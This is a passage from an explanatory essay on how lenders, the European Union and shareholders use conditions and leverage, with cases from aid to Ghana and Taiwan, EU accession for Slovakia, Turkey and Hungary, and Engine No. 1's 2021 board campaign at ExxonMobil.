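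Funding from a rival weakens a lender's leverage only if it can replace what the lender offers. In 2008 a group of Chinese companies negotiated a $9.2 billion deal with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, worth at least 90 per cent of the country's annual output, to provide infrastructure in exchange for mining rights. Signing it would have disqualified the Congo from a large programme of debt relief from the World Bank, the IMF and Western governments. The Congo cut the loan to $3 billion and dropped the mining security. China could not offer comparable debt relief, because only a country's existing creditors can forgive what it owes them.

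### Making the refusal believable

If the main problem is that donors pay even when recipients don't meet the conditions, one solution is to make it harder for donors to pay. In Svensson's model, a donor can get better results by giving its money to an agency that cares less about poverty than the donor does. Recipients expect the agency to refuse if they don't meet the conditions, so they are more likely to meet them and the agency has to refuse less often. But the donor's government may overrule the agency when a crisis gets press coverage, and the agency's staff may be as keen to spend their budget as staff elsewhere.

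Svensson also proposed in 2003 that donors announce a total for a group of countries and divide it according to how much each had reformed, instead of setting aside a fixed sum for each country. With a fixed sum, an official who refuses one government has no other use for the money. A shared fund makes refusal easier because the official can give the money to a government that has reformed, and that government will complain if it goes to one that has not. The scheme works best when the countries face similar conditions. If a drought ruins one country's programme, its people will lose aid through no fault of their own.

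A narrower fix, based on Villanger's model, would be for donors to guarantee their own companies' contracts in the borrowing country, so that the companies no longer depend on the loan being paid out. This would have removed some of the pressure on Kanbur in Ghana, but it would also have made it easier for the government to stop paying contractors.

The strictest way for a donor to commit itself is to announce a date when aid will end. In May 1964 the United States said it would stop aid to Taiwan after June 1965. According to a study that Kanbur quotes, the Taiwanese government responded by easing controls on trade and payments, promoting exports and welcoming Japanese investment, which it had been unenthusiastic about. This is close to the first row of the table above, in which a government with no donor to rely on has reason to reform. However, Taiwan's economy had already been developing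 for years, and the study gave much of the credit to the gradual pace of the reduction. Kanbur thought that suddenly stopping aid to Mozambique would have caused major turmoil.

### Choosing borrowers that already want to reform

After the failures of the 1980s and 1990s, many economists advised donors to stop trying to buy reform and instead fund governments that had already shown they wanted it. This avoids most of the problems with threats, but it also gives up on changing the recipient's mind, because a government chosen for its commitment would probably have reformed without the loan. Choosing recipients this way can still be a good use of money if aid does more good under better policies.

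Donors first have to find out who is committed to a programme. A finance minister may sign one without the cabinet's support, and Kanbur notes that elections in a new democracy may be a weak guide to whether the country agrees on a strategy. He suggests national conferences where the government presents its plans to business and civil society as well as donors. However, a government that wants the money has an incentive to make the conference look harmonious.

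Donors also find it hard to stay selective. Birdsall, Claessens and Diwan (2002), in *Policy Selectivity Forgone*, found that African countries with high debts, mostly owed to international institutions, received more money when their policies were bad. A likely explanation is that new loans helped keep the old ones from default. A lender that has already lent a country a lot risks losing money if it leaves, and the borrower knows this. The paper concludes that broad debt relief might let donors be selective again, but would not guarantee it. In May 2023 the IMF approved a new $3 billion programme for Ghana, its seventeenth since independence.

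### Paying for results

Another proposal is to pay for outcomes, such as children vaccinated or in school, rather than for policies. The government chooses its own methods, so the donor doesn't need to know which law or budget rule will work. The donor pays only after the result appears, which makes this an advance condition in the strict sense.

Paying for results is difficult mainly because results are hard to measure and may depend on events outside the government's control. Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, once paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as vaccinated. *Tracking Progress Towards Universal Childhood Immunisation* (Lim et al., 2008) found that household surveys showed only about half the increase that governments had reported. The payments had rewarded higher reported numbers, whether or not more children were vaccinated.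 Better surveys would help, but they cost money and take time, and the government needs to pay its nurses in the meantime. A poor government may also do everything right and still miss its target because of a war in a neighbouring country. If the donor pays anyway out of sympathy, it faces the Samaritan's dilemma again, because governments that expect such help have less reason to meet their targets.

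### Helping reformers inside the government

Governments are usually divided over reform. The finance ministry may want to cut a subsidy that the agriculture ministry wants to keep, and a loan can help one side against the other. The money can compensate people who lose from the reform, and a minister can tell opponents that rejecting the reform will cost the country money. In *The IMF and Economic Development* (2003), the political scientist James Vreeland gives the example of Uruguay, whose president sought an IMF agreement in 1990 when the country had no pressing need for the money. The president wanted support for reforms that faced strong opposition at home.

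This kind of lending needs much less leverage, since someone in power already wants the condition. But it depends on the reformers staying in office, and opponents can accuse them of serving foreigners. Outside money may also strengthen the people who administer it instead of the reformers the donor meant to help. Kanbur describes how a project's staff in a ministry often sided with the donor officials who funded it against the finance ministry and the donor's own economists. Winning these fights benefited the project staff but did almost nothing for the country.

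### When payment weakens the wish to act

A reward can weaken the reasons a recipient already has, an effect economists call crowding out. The inequality assumes that a reward adds to those reasons. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people in a Swiss community that was a possible site for a nuclear waste store. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), their paper on the survey, reports that 51 per cent were willing to accept the store. When the interviewers said that parliament would pay residents compensation, the share fell to 25 per cent, and raising the sum made almost no difference. The paper argues that many people had been willing out of civic duty, and that the offer of money turned the question into one of price.

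Suppose a government values a reform at $15 million for its own sake and the reform costs $12 million, so it plans to go ahead. A lender then offers a loan, worth $5 million to the government, on condition that it carries out the reform. If the offer makes the reform look like a foreign demand and cuts its value at home to $6 million, the reform and loan together are worth $11 million, which is less than the cost. The government then refuses a reform it would have carried out if the lender had offered nothing.

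A survey of Swiss residents is weak evidence about finance ministries, which have many motives and are used to being paid, but the experience of heavily aided governments suggests the same thing. Kanbur argues that donors in Africa responded to weak local administration by taking over more and more decisions about public spending. This further weakened local capacity and the will to take charge and face hard choices, which then seemed to justify even closer control. He would prefer donors to discuss the government's overall plan, contribute to a common pool if they found it reasonable, and stop tracing their own money through the budget. Donors would have to give up some control over individual projects, and he thought taxpayers in rich countries might give less as a result.

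## European Union conditions on candidates and members

The European Union (EU) can offer governments membership, which no development bank can. A country that joins gets full access to a very large market, money for its poorer regions and a vote on EU decisions. At a summit in Copenhagen in 1993, EU leaders set the conditions for formerly communist countries to join. Candidates had to be democracies that respected the rule of law and minorities, have market economies able to cope with competition, and adopt the EU's whole body of law, some 80,000 pages. Eight of these countries joined in May 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007.

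A candidate that refuses the European Union's conditions cannot join. Once a country joins, it already has the membership it wanted, the other members cannot expel it, and it can block many of their decisions. The same government can therefore be much harder to steer a year after joining than a year before.

### The external incentives model

The political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier set out the external incentives model in *Governance by conditionality* (2004). The model treats accession as a bargain in which a government adopts a rule if the reward is worth more to it than the domestic cost of adoption. If the government refuses, the EU usually withholds the reward without further punishment, so the compliance inequality compares (p − q)B with C. Four factors decide whether the bargain works.

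Whether a government complies depends partly on how clear the condition is. A government told only to strengthen the rule of law can delay or take the wrong measures, whereas a request to amend a particular law leaves less room for either. The government also needs to know which conditions the EU really insists on.

The size and timing of the reward also matter. Membership is worth far more than a trade agreement, but a government facing an election next year may care little about joining in fifteen years. Smaller rewards can work if they come soon. When the EU made the start of membership talks depend on the arrest of General Gotovina, a suspected war criminal, Croatia cooperated with the tribunal in The Hague.

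The promise of admission and the threat of exclusion are hard to make credible at the same time. A club with little to gain from a new member can credibly threaten to keep it out, but it may also find reasons not to admit a country that has complied. Once officials on both sides have spent years preparing for accession, the candidate can easily believe the promise but has less reason to believe the threat.

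Finally, how hard it is for a government to comply depends on who loses from the rule and whether they can block it. Coalition partners, courts, ministries and interest groups can all block a rule. Compliance is hardest when a government expects that meeting the condition will remove it from power.

Latvia and Estonia give a rough test of the EU's threat to withhold membership talks. Both had large Russian-speaking minorities, but in 1997 the EU invited Estonia to start talks and left Latvia out. Haughton's *When Does the EU Make a Difference* (2007) describes how Latvia's parliament then passed a law requiring even private businesses to work in Latvian. Finland, which held the EU's rotating presidency, warned that the law could cost Latvia its invitation. Latvia's president refused to sign it, and parliament passed a milder version days before the summit of December 1999. Estonia, whose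 talks had already begun, made less progress on minority policy that year.

Broader comparisons support the same conclusion. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) followed 36 countries near the EU from 1988 to 2004 and found strong effects on democracy where the EU offered membership in return for political reform. *Coming together or drifting apart* (Börzel and Schimmelfennig, 2017) also found a robust effect of accession conditions. However, the EU may have offered membership mainly to countries that were likely to reform anyway.

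Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier later tested their model on Turkey, the Western Balkans and the new members after accession. They kept its core but gave more weight to credibility, which they found to be the most important factor. They also relaxed their original assumption that a condition is always a burden on the government. In *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2017), the conference version of their reassessment, they accept that a government may instead welcome a condition as help against opponents at home, as Uruguay's president did in seeking an IMF agreement.

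In the final version of that paper, Sedelmeier and Schimmelfennig (2019) concede two limits. The model's terms are so abstract that researchers have to define them separately for each setting before they can test them. The model also assumes generally favourable background conditions without specifying them. A functioning state is probably one, since Bosnia and Kosovo made little progress under the same offer. The abstractness is the more serious problem, because a researcher who knows that a government refused can usually find a reason to call the promise or the threat weak.

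### Slovakia before and after 1998

Vladimír Mečiar, Slovakia's prime minister from 1994 to 1998, wanted his country to join the EU but governed in ways that the EU considered undemocratic. The EU sent formal protest notes in November 1994 and October 1995, and the United States sent its own two days after the second. The notes had little effect. In December 1997 EU leaders invited five formerly communist countries to begin membership talks but left Slovakia out because it did not meet the EU's democratic condition.

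Mečiar did not give way after the EU carried out its threat. The EU had criticised his government's campaign against the country's president, Michal Kováč. After the refusal, the government stepped up its campaign against Kováč and other opponents, whom it blamed for damaging Slovakia's name. Haughton argues that Mečiar and his allies would not accept the limits that the conditions would have put on how they governed, even in return for membership. In the inequality, C was therefore higher than anything the EU could put on the other side.

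Mečiar lost power after the 1998 election. The new government under Mikuláš Dzurinda made EU entry its priority and fast-tracked laws through parliament. It passed a law on minority languages in July 1999, and that December the EU invited Slovakia to start membership talks. Slovakia joined in 2004, with the countries that had started talks two years earlier.

Scholars disagree about how much of this the EU caused. Vachudova (2001), in *The Leverage of International Institutions on Democratizing States*, argues that the EU helped remove Mečiar by influencing voters and the opposition. Exclusion damaged his claim to be leading Slovakia towards the West and gave moderate parties a popular cause. Western advisers also coached opposition politicians. Nationalist governments lost elections in a similar way in Romania, Bulgaria, Croatia and Serbia between 1996 and 2000.

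Haughton thinks this gives the EU too much credit. Mečiar's opponents used the rejection in their campaign, but they mainly wanted to end his style of rule. Even the minority language law owed more to the ethnic Hungarian party in the new coalition than to the EU. The EU may have done more to hold that coalition together. The Hungarian party nearly walked out in 2001, and foreign politicians who feared for Slovakia's accession seem to have helped persuade it to stay.

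In both accounts, the EU did not change Mečiar's conduct in office, and voters had to replace him first. The EU's influence is easier to see under the next government. In November 2000 the Commission, the EU's executive, criticised the weak independence of Slovakia's judges. Three months later parliament passed the largest constitutional amendment since the country became independent, which opened the way to judicial reform. The Commission also criticised the treatment of the Roma minority, but the government responded mainly with declarations. This demand was vaguer, and the EU was unlikely to block accession over it, partly because some existing members had poor records of their own.

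### Turkey and a promise that lost credibility

Turkey became an official candidate for EU membership in 1999. After the AKP came to power in 2002, it passed democratic reforms that earned Turkey the start of membership talks in 2005. The EU was in a strong bargaining position and could credibly threaten to keep Turkey out. It accounted for over 40 per cent of Turkey's trade, while Turkey accounted for little more than 4 per cent of the EU's.

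Turkey had reason to doubt the EU's promise of membership. Between 2005 and 2010, surveys found that 55 to 59 per cent of people in the EU opposed Turkish membership, and most of those opposed it whether or not Turkey met the conditions. Austria and France announced that they would hold referendums on it. The EU described the talks as open-ended, which it had not done for earlier candidates. Turkey also refused to extend its customs union to Cyprus, a member since 2004, so the EU blocked part of the talks. By 2017 about half of the negotiating chapters were frozen, mostly because of vetoes by Cyprus and France.

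Suppose a government values membership at 100 and puts the burden of reform at 40. If it can't join without reform, it will reform when it sees a 50 per cent chance of admission afterwards, but not when it sees a 30 per cent chance. The EU can lower the government's estimate of that chance without changing its conditions. Baysan found statistical support for the view that the credibility of a membership offer depends on informal political signals as well as formal decisions, so a hostile remark by a prominent leader can weaken an offer that is still officially open.

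Turkish reform slowed after 2005, and from about 2010 the government began to reverse it. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier treat this as the clearest case of the EU losing influence because its promise of membership lost credibility. Saatcioglu argues instead that the governing AKP never had a credible promise of membership, and that it reformed because most voters favoured joining and its religious supporters hoped for more religious freedom. If so, the reforms may have stopped because they no longer helped the AKP at home.

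The country then called Macedonia gives better evidence than Turkey, where the EU's promise of membership and the party's domestic motives changed at around the same time. Macedonia reformed quickly after becoming a candidate in 2005, but reform slowed after Greece began blocking the start of membership talks in 2009 because of a dispute over the country's name. Reform picked up briefly in 2012 and 2013, when new talks with the EU seemed likely to proceed despite the dispute. The government's effort rose and fell with the prospect of membership, as the model predicts.

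### Why leverage falls after a country joins

Suppose a government values membership at €10 billion and would give up €3 billion to avoid having independent courts. As a candidate, it sees a 90 per cent chance of admission if it reforms the courts and a 10 per cent chance if it does not. Reform therefore raises its chance of admission by 80 percentage points, which is worth €8 billion. This exceeds €3 billion, so it reforms. Once the country has joined, it keeps its membership whatever happens to the courts, so membership is no longer a reason to keep the reform. If the government sees a 25 per cent chance of a €2 billion penalty for undoing the reform, its remaining incentive to keep it is only €0.5 billion. This is less than €3 billion, so it will undo the reform unless doing so is difficult or unpopular.

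The EU anticipated this problem with Bulgaria and Romania. When their accession talks ended, it kept the right to postpone their entry by up to a year if they stopped reforming. The Commission also delayed its verdict in 2006 to keep them uncertain, and Haughton notes some improvement in justice and policing as a result. But the treaty guaranteed both countries entry by January 2008, so the EU could threaten only a short delay. In 2008, after they had joined, it froze some of Bulgaria's EU funds over corruption. *Do Markets Punish EU Backsliders*, a report published by the Wilson Center, describes this as a rare case of the EU carrying out a threat against a member.

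After 2004, the new members' compliance depended on the type of rule. They kept complying with single market rules, such as those on product standards and competition. Between 2008 and 2015, most of them received fewer formal warnings a year for breaking EU law than most of the older members, with Poland the main exception. Studies of how governments applied EU directives did not find a generally worse record among the new members, although some researchers had suspected that they had only copied the rules into their statute books.

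New members have complied with EU law better than the external incentives model predicted. This is partly because the Commission can take a member to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines, so the threat of a penalty is credible. Complying also carries less political risk for governments, since ministers rarely lose office over rules such as product standards. Countries that had set up specialised offices for EU law before joining complied better afterwards, so some of what the EU required for entry seems to have lasted after the incentive of membership had gone.

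Democracy fared worse, though not immediately. *The EU’s political conditionality and post-accession tendencies* (2008) found mixed results overall, with some further progress, in Slovakia and Latvia during their first three years as members. Serious backsliding came later, in Hungary from 2010 and Poland from 2015, as governments concentrated power and weakened the checks on it.

The treaty's main remedy for such cases, Article 7, allows the EU to suspend some of a member's rights, including its vote. But every other government must first agree that a serious and persistent breach exists, so a single ally can block the suspension.

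Romania is a partial exception. Its government openly violated the rule of law to impeach an unpopular president, but largely gave way when EU leaders objected. The president was unlikely to win another election, so the government had little to lose by backing down. The governments of Hungary and Poland depended more on the practices the EU wanted them to end.

### Hungary, a member with a veto

Viktor Orbán became prime minister of Hungary in 2010 with a majority large enough to rewrite the constitution. The EU could make him change specific policies that broke EU law. For example, after the Commission challenged a law that forced older judges to retire, Hungary complied, but by compensating the judges rather than reinstating them, so the government kept most of what it had gained. The European Parliament started the Article 7 procedure in 2018, but it stalled.

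In December 2020 the EU adopted a regulation that made money from its budget conditional on the rule of law. The Commission can propose suspending a member's funds if breaches of the rule of law put EU money at serious risk. The Council, where the member governments vote, then decides by qualified majority (55 per cent of members representing 65 per cent of the population), so a single ally can no longer block the suspension. However, the breach must affect EU money fairly directly, so the regulation applies much more easily to corrupt public contracts than to pressure on newspapers.

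Hungary and Poland could not stop the regulation, so they blocked the EU's seven-year budget and pandemic recovery fund, which needed every member's consent. They lifted the veto after the other leaders agreed that the Commission would not use the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on it. The court upheld it in February 2022, by which time the two governments had delayed its use by more than a year.

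In December 2022 the Council used the regulation to suspend 55 per cent of the commitments in three of Hungary's cohesion funding programmes, which pay for development in poorer regions. The Law Society of Ireland's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026) puts the sum at €6.3 billion. The Council also restricted funding for the public interest trusts that run many Hungarian universities, which affected the universities' access to the Erasmus+ student exchange and the Horizon Europe research programme.

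The Commission held back other money under separate rules. It blocked further cohesion funds until Hungary made its courts more independent, and it would pay from the recovery fund only after Hungary met a list of "super milestones", many of them about corruption.

### The payment of December 2023

On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary's judicial reform was sufficient and released €10.2 billion. EU leaders were to meet the next day to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, a step that required Hungary's consent. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) noted that Orbán's government had already said it would tie the decisions on Ukraine to receiving its full entitlement of about €30 billion. At the summit, Orbán left the room while the other leaders approved the talks. But he blocked a €50 billion aid package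 for Ukraine until February 2024.

The Commission denied any bargain and said it had to pay because Hungary had passed the reforms it had asked for. Many members of the European Parliament believed the Commission had paid for Orbán's cooperation. In March 2024 the Parliament sued the Commission in the Court of Justice, arguing that the reforms fell short.

The timing fits either account. Hungary had changed its laws on the courts that year, so the Commission got something for the money it released, and it left most of the other money frozen. But the summit gave the Commission a strong reason to judge a borderline reform generously. Unlike the donor in the Samaritan's dilemma, the EU was under pressure because Hungary could block something unrelated that the other members badly wanted. As the war in Ukraine became more urgent, the EU had more to lose by keeping Hungary's money frozen, and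 Orbán could reasonably set q higher.

A member state's veto also makes legitimate payments to it look suspicious. In October 2025 the Commission let Hungary move €545 million of cohesion money to new priorities, and members of the European Parliament worried that the Commission was giving in to Hungary again. The Commission told Euronews that it would not pay out the money while Hungary did not meet a condition on academic freedom (*EU to release €545 million of frozen funds for Hungary*).

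Hungary kept using its veto. In early 2026 it held up a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine for two months. Liboreiro (2026), in *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*, reports that the impasse ended in late April, after Orbán lost an election. According to Kyiv Post, Hungary later dropped a two-year block on another €6.6 billion of support.

### The money after the 2026 election

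Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán on 12 April 2026, with a majority large enough to make deep changes quickly. On 29 May, about three weeks after the new government took office, Magyar and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a deal to unlock €16.4 billion for Hungary. Cyprus Mail's *EU Commission agrees to unlock €16.4 billion for Hungary* (2026) gives her breakdown of the money, which covers the last three rows of the table below.

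| Money | Main condition | Position by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €10.2 billion in cohesion funds | Independent courts | Released in December 2023 |
| €10 billion from the recovery fund | "Super milestones" and a revised investment plan | Hungary said on 31 August that it had met every condition |
| €4.2 billion in cohesion funds suspended under the 2020 regulation | Action on corruption and public contracts | Council lifted the suspension in October |
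| €2.2 billion in cohesion funds | Academic freedom, including an end to the public interest trusts | Due as Hungary completes the reforms |

The recovery fund expires at the end of 2026, and Hungary had to meet the fund's conditions by 31 August. Hungary agreed to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget and which Orbán had refused to join. It also gave its anti-corruption authority more power. Xinhua's *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds* (2026) reports the transport minister's claim that Hungary had adopted more than 100 pieces of legislation in the process.

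In October the Council restored Hungary's access to only part of the €6.3 billion it had suspended in 2022, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). Suspended commitments expire if they stay frozen too long, and Hungary lost about €1 billion this way at the end of 2024. These losses made the threat more credible, because Orbán could not wait and collect the whole sum later. The October decision also lifted the restrictions on universities, though the government expects students and researchers to rejoin the EU programmes only in spring 2027.

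Some of the old suspicion remained after the change of government. *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress* (Pala, 2026) reports that Magyar had to deny that the money was linked to the opening of the first chapter of Ukraine's membership talks. He said corruption had held up the funds and that his government had needed only a few weeks to reach an agreement.

As in Slovakia, the leader facing the penalty did not make the changes the EU most wanted, but his successor quickly did. Independent prosecutors and cleaner public contracts threatened the system that kept Orbán in power. Magyar had promised voters he would fight corruption, so most of the conditions did him little political harm and some helped him.

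The freeze may also have helped Magyar win, since he campaigned on recovering the money. That would fit Vachudova's account of how outside pressure works through an opposition. But the economy had also stagnated for three years, Orbán had been in office for sixteen, and many voters were angry about corruption, so it is hard to estimate how much the freeze contributed. It more clearly affected the pace of reform. Magyar would probably have passed many of the same anti-corruption laws without the EU, but he would have had much less reason to pass them by the end of August.

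## A small shareholder and ExxonMobil

In Slovakia and Hungary, the European Union got most of what it wanted only after voters replaced the leaders who were refusing. Shareholders can do something similar in a company, because they elect its board, which appoints the chief executive and oversees strategy. In May 2021, Engine No. 1, a six-month-old investment firm, won three of the twelve board seats at ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company, against the wishes of its management.

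When it began its campaign, Engine No. 1 owned 917,400 of ExxonMobil's roughly 4.23 billion shares, or about 0.02 per cent. Selling them would hardly have affected the company. But Engine No. 1 also had the right to nominate directors, and larger shareholders might vote for its candidates. ExxonMobil could find other buyers for its shares, but it had no substitute for the shareholders' votes, because any new buyer would also get to vote.

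### The case against the board

Engine No. 1 opened its campaign on 7 December 2020 by filing a *Schedule 14A* containing a letter to the board that was mostly about money. Over ten years ExxonMobil's shareholders had lost 20 per cent, even counting dividends, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies had returned 277 per cent. The return on its oil and gas production projects had fallen from about 35 per cent a year in 2001–10 to about 6 per cent in 2015–19. The company had nevertheless planned to spend about $30 billion a year until 2025 to raise output by a quarter. None of its independent directors had any other experience of the energy industry.

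In its letter, the shareholder asked for four new directors, a stricter test for new projects, executive pay tied more closely to shareholders' returns, and serious consideration of cleaner energy. It treated climate change as a business risk. If governments cut the use of oil, a company that had planned only for rising demand would own fields that nobody would pay to develop.

The four candidates had all worked in energy. Gregory Goff had run an oil refiner, Kaisa Hietala had led the renewable fuels business of the Finnish company Neste, Alexander Karsner had been a US assistant secretary of energy, and Anders Runevad had run the wind turbine maker Vestas. CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, held more than $300 million of ExxonMobil shares and backed the candidates on the first day.

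Charlie Penner, who led the campaign, then held more than a hundred meetings with institutional investors. *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (Van Wert, 2021), a business school case study, argues that Penner needed to appeal to investors who cared little about the environment, and that climate proposals did better when they looked like questions of good management. At the 2021 meeting, a proposal for a report on environmental spending got 5.3 per cent of the vote, while one for a report on climate lobbying got 64.2 per cent. The reports were on different subjects, so the framing may explain only part of the gap.

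### What the company offered before the vote

ExxonMobil made several concessions during the campaign. BNN Bloomberg's *Exxon pushed for net zero goal by activist shareholder* lists a new goal for cutting emissions, the first figures for emissions from customers burning its fuel, and $3 billion for carbon capture and other technologies. ExxonMobil also appointed a new director in February 2021 and two more in March. The appointments won over the hedge fund D.E. Shaw, but not Engine No. 1.

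These steps cost ExxonMobil little. Van Wert calculates that the $3 billion, spread over five years, came to 2.4 per cent of its planned investment. The company may already have been planning some of the steps, since it announced emissions measures in the same month as the letter. Engine No. 1 could not claim credit for the largest concession, which came a week before the campaign began, when ExxonMobil, with its debts at a record level, cut planned investment for 2022–25 to between $20 billion and $25 billion a year.

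### How the large funds voted

ExxonMobil's three largest shareholders were Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, which mainly run index funds. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500, so its managers cannot easily sell shares in a company they dislike. Together the three firms controlled about 21 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares and close to 30 per cent of the votes actually cast.

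Eight of ExxonMobil's nominees won easily, which left eight people competing for four seats. The certified vote counts below come from ExxonMobil's *Form 8-K/A* (2021). Van Wert lists which funds supported each of Engine No. 1's candidates.

| Candidate | Nominated by | Votes (million) | Support among the three largest holders | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaisa Hietala | Engine No. 1 | 1,511 | BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street | Yes |
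| Gregory Goff | Engine No. 1 | 1,426 | BlackRock, Vanguard | Yes |
| Alexander Karsner | Engine No. 1 | 1,218 | BlackRock, State Street | Yes |
| Steven Kandarian | ExxonMobil | 1,173 | Not listed | Yes |
| Douglas Oberhelman | ExxonMobil | 1,145 | Not listed | No |
| Wan Zulkiflee | ExxonMobil | 1,100 | Not listed | No |
| Samuel Palmisano | ExxonMobil | 1,098 | Not listed | No |
| Anders Runevad | Engine No. 1 | 295 | None | No |

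Karsner beat Oberhelman, the closest losing candidate, by about 73 million votes. BlackRock's 6.6 per cent stake carried roughly 280 million votes, so Karsner would almost certainly have lost without them. Wan Zulkiflee, whom ExxonMobil had added to its board in February, lost his seat after less than four months.

BlackRock and Vanguard had rarely sided with activists before. Between 2015 and 2019, each supported fewer than 5 per cent of shareholder proposals on environmental, social and governance matters. ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock and Vanguard Played Key Roles in Exxon's Shareholder Proxy Vote* (2021) gives their stated reasons. BlackRock wanted ExxonMobil to do more about the energy transition to protect long-term shareholder value. Vanguard cited the board's lack of energy experience, doubts about its independence, and a climate strategy that lagged behind those of ExxonMobil's peers.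 MSCI's *Exxon Mobil* (2021) suggests that the company's weak finances contributed to the defeat. In 2020 it issued more new debt than it paid out in dividends and share buybacks.

The funds already held these votes, and some had been complaining about ExxonMobil for years. Engine No. 1 gave them competent candidates and a public deadline. Catherine Howarth of the campaign group ShareAction said in InvestmentNews' *Shareholder victory over Exxon emboldens ESG supporters* that Engine No. 1 had "forced all these big investors to take a side". This is close to what Abbott and colleagues call orchestration, although here the intermediaries were far stronger than the firm that enlisted them.

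### New directors, and mostly the old strategy

Some of ExxonMobil's plans changed after the vote. In January 2022 it announced an ambition to reach net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. It raised planned spending on lower-emission projects to about $15 billion for 2022–27, and by December 2024 it was talking of up to $30 billion for 2025–30. In 2023 it agreed to buy Denbury, which owned a large network of carbon dioxide pipelines, for $4.9 billion. A supporter of the campaign can cite these plans as evidence that a company that had once dismissed emissions targets as a "beauty competition" really changed course.

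However, in October 2023 ExxonMobil agreed to pay $59.5 billion for Pioneer Natural Resources, a Texas shale oil producer, about twelve times the price of Denbury. ExxonMobil's net zero ambition leaves out the emissions from customers burning its products, which are far larger than those from its operations. In December 2025 the company cut its planned lower-emission spending by about a third, to $20 billion. It plans to invest a total of $28 billion to $33 billion a year in 2026–30, about as much as in the plan Engine No. 1 had attacked, although prices have risen since and the company now has Pioneer's fields to develop.

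Chevron, ExxonMobil's closest American rival, gives a rough idea of what ExxonMobil would have done without the new directors. Chevron adopted a net zero aspiration for its own oil and gas production in October 2021 without losing a board seat, and two years later it agreed to buy the oil producer Hess for $53 billion. It may have acted on emissions partly because it had watched ExxonMobil lose. Even so, the similarity between the two companies suggests that the new directors had a modest effect on ExxonMobil's strategy, and that oil prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had a much larger one.

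The coalition behind the new directors had never agreed that ExxonMobil should move away from oil, and many of its members wanted better returns. Once high prices had produced record profits, they had little reason to threaten the board again. Proposals for emissions targets in line with the Paris climate agreement won 27 per cent of the vote in 2022 and 11 per cent in 2023. ESG Today's *BlackRock Supports Fewer Climate Resolutions at Exxon, Chevron* (2022) reported that BlackRock supported a smaller share of climate proposals at the two companies in 2022. BlackRock explained that companies needed to invest in several energy sources after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

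### The company goes after its critics

In January 2024 ExxonMobil sued two of its shareholders, the American investment firm Arjuna Capital and the Dutch group Follow This, after they submitted another proposal asking it to cut emissions faster. A company that wants to leave a proposal off the ballot normally asks the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to confirm that it will not object. Vanguard's *Director elections at Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2024) explains that ExxonMobil went to court because it believed the SEC was not enforcing its own rules, including one that lets companies exclude repeat proposals that got little support in earlier votes.

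ExxonMobil had an arguable case under that rule. Arjuna and Follow This soon withdrew the proposal, but the company continued the suit. A judge dismissed the claim against Follow This in May. The case against Arjuna ended in June, after Arjuna promised not to submit such proposals again. Critics such as Majority Action (2024) also objected that ExxonMobil had named and disparaged its investors in the documents it sent out before that year's meeting.

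After the lawsuit, shareholders who made a proposal risked being sued, when until then they had needed little more than some shares and a letter. Large shareholders disagreed about whether to punish the board for suing. CalPERS (2024), the main pension fund for California's public employees, voted against every sitting director and said the suit threatened to silence shareholders everywhere. Vanguard questioned why the company was still in court, but backed the whole board because it saw no evidence of harm to shareholder returns. All the directors kept their seats.

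ExxonMobil then made it easier for small investors to support the board. In September 2025 it got regulatory approval for a programme that lets individual shareholders sign up to vote automatically as the board recommends. New York City's comptroller proposed adding other options, including a way to vote against management. Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026) reports that only 23.5 per cent of votes supported the proposal.

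Such a programme could decide a close election. In 2021 the holders of about 1.19 billion ExxonMobil shares did not vote. If just over 6 per cent of those shares had been voted automatically for the company's nominees, Karsner would have lost.

At the same meeting in May 2026, shareholders approved moving the company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas, with 71.3 per cent of votes in favour. A recent Texas law lets companies set a minimum shareholding for investors who want to sue, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Exxon wins shareholder backing for legal move to Texas*. ExxonMobil said it did not plan to set one, and both of Vanguard's voting teams accepted that the move preserved the main shareholder rights. Glass Lewis, one of the two main firms that advise funds on how to vote, objected to the new bylaws under one of its voting policies, as described in Vanguard's *ExxonMobil redomiciliation*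 (2026). It argued that the bylaws in effect ended shareholders' right to act by written consent between meetings, because every shareholder would have to agree.

The other main adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services, also opposed the move. Texas's attorney general then sued it for allegedly misleading investors, citing this advice as one reason (Duke, 2026, *ExxonMobil shareholders approve moving company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas*). Both firms had recommended some of Engine No. 1's candidates in 2021. A small shareholder trying to repeat that campaign would need allies who now have more to lose by helping.

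### How often private pressure works

Most shareholder pressure takes place in private letters and meetings. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) studied 2,152 requests that one large asset manager made to 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009, asking them to change their conduct on environmental, social and governance matters. Of these requests, 18 per cent succeeded. They were more likely to succeed when the company had a reputation to protect and the capacity to make the change. Working with other investors also helped environmental and social requests succeed.

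In the year after a successful request, the company's shares did about 7 percentage points better than expected. After an unsuccessful one, there was no clear effect. This doesn't show that the requests caused the gains, because a well-run company may be more likely both to agree to a sensible request and to do well afterwards. The gains do suggest that many of the successful requests had a low or even negative C.

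### Why selling the shares does so little

Investors who fail to persuade a company can sell their shares, hoping to make it more expensive for the company to raise money. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that the effect is too small to matter for most investment decisions.

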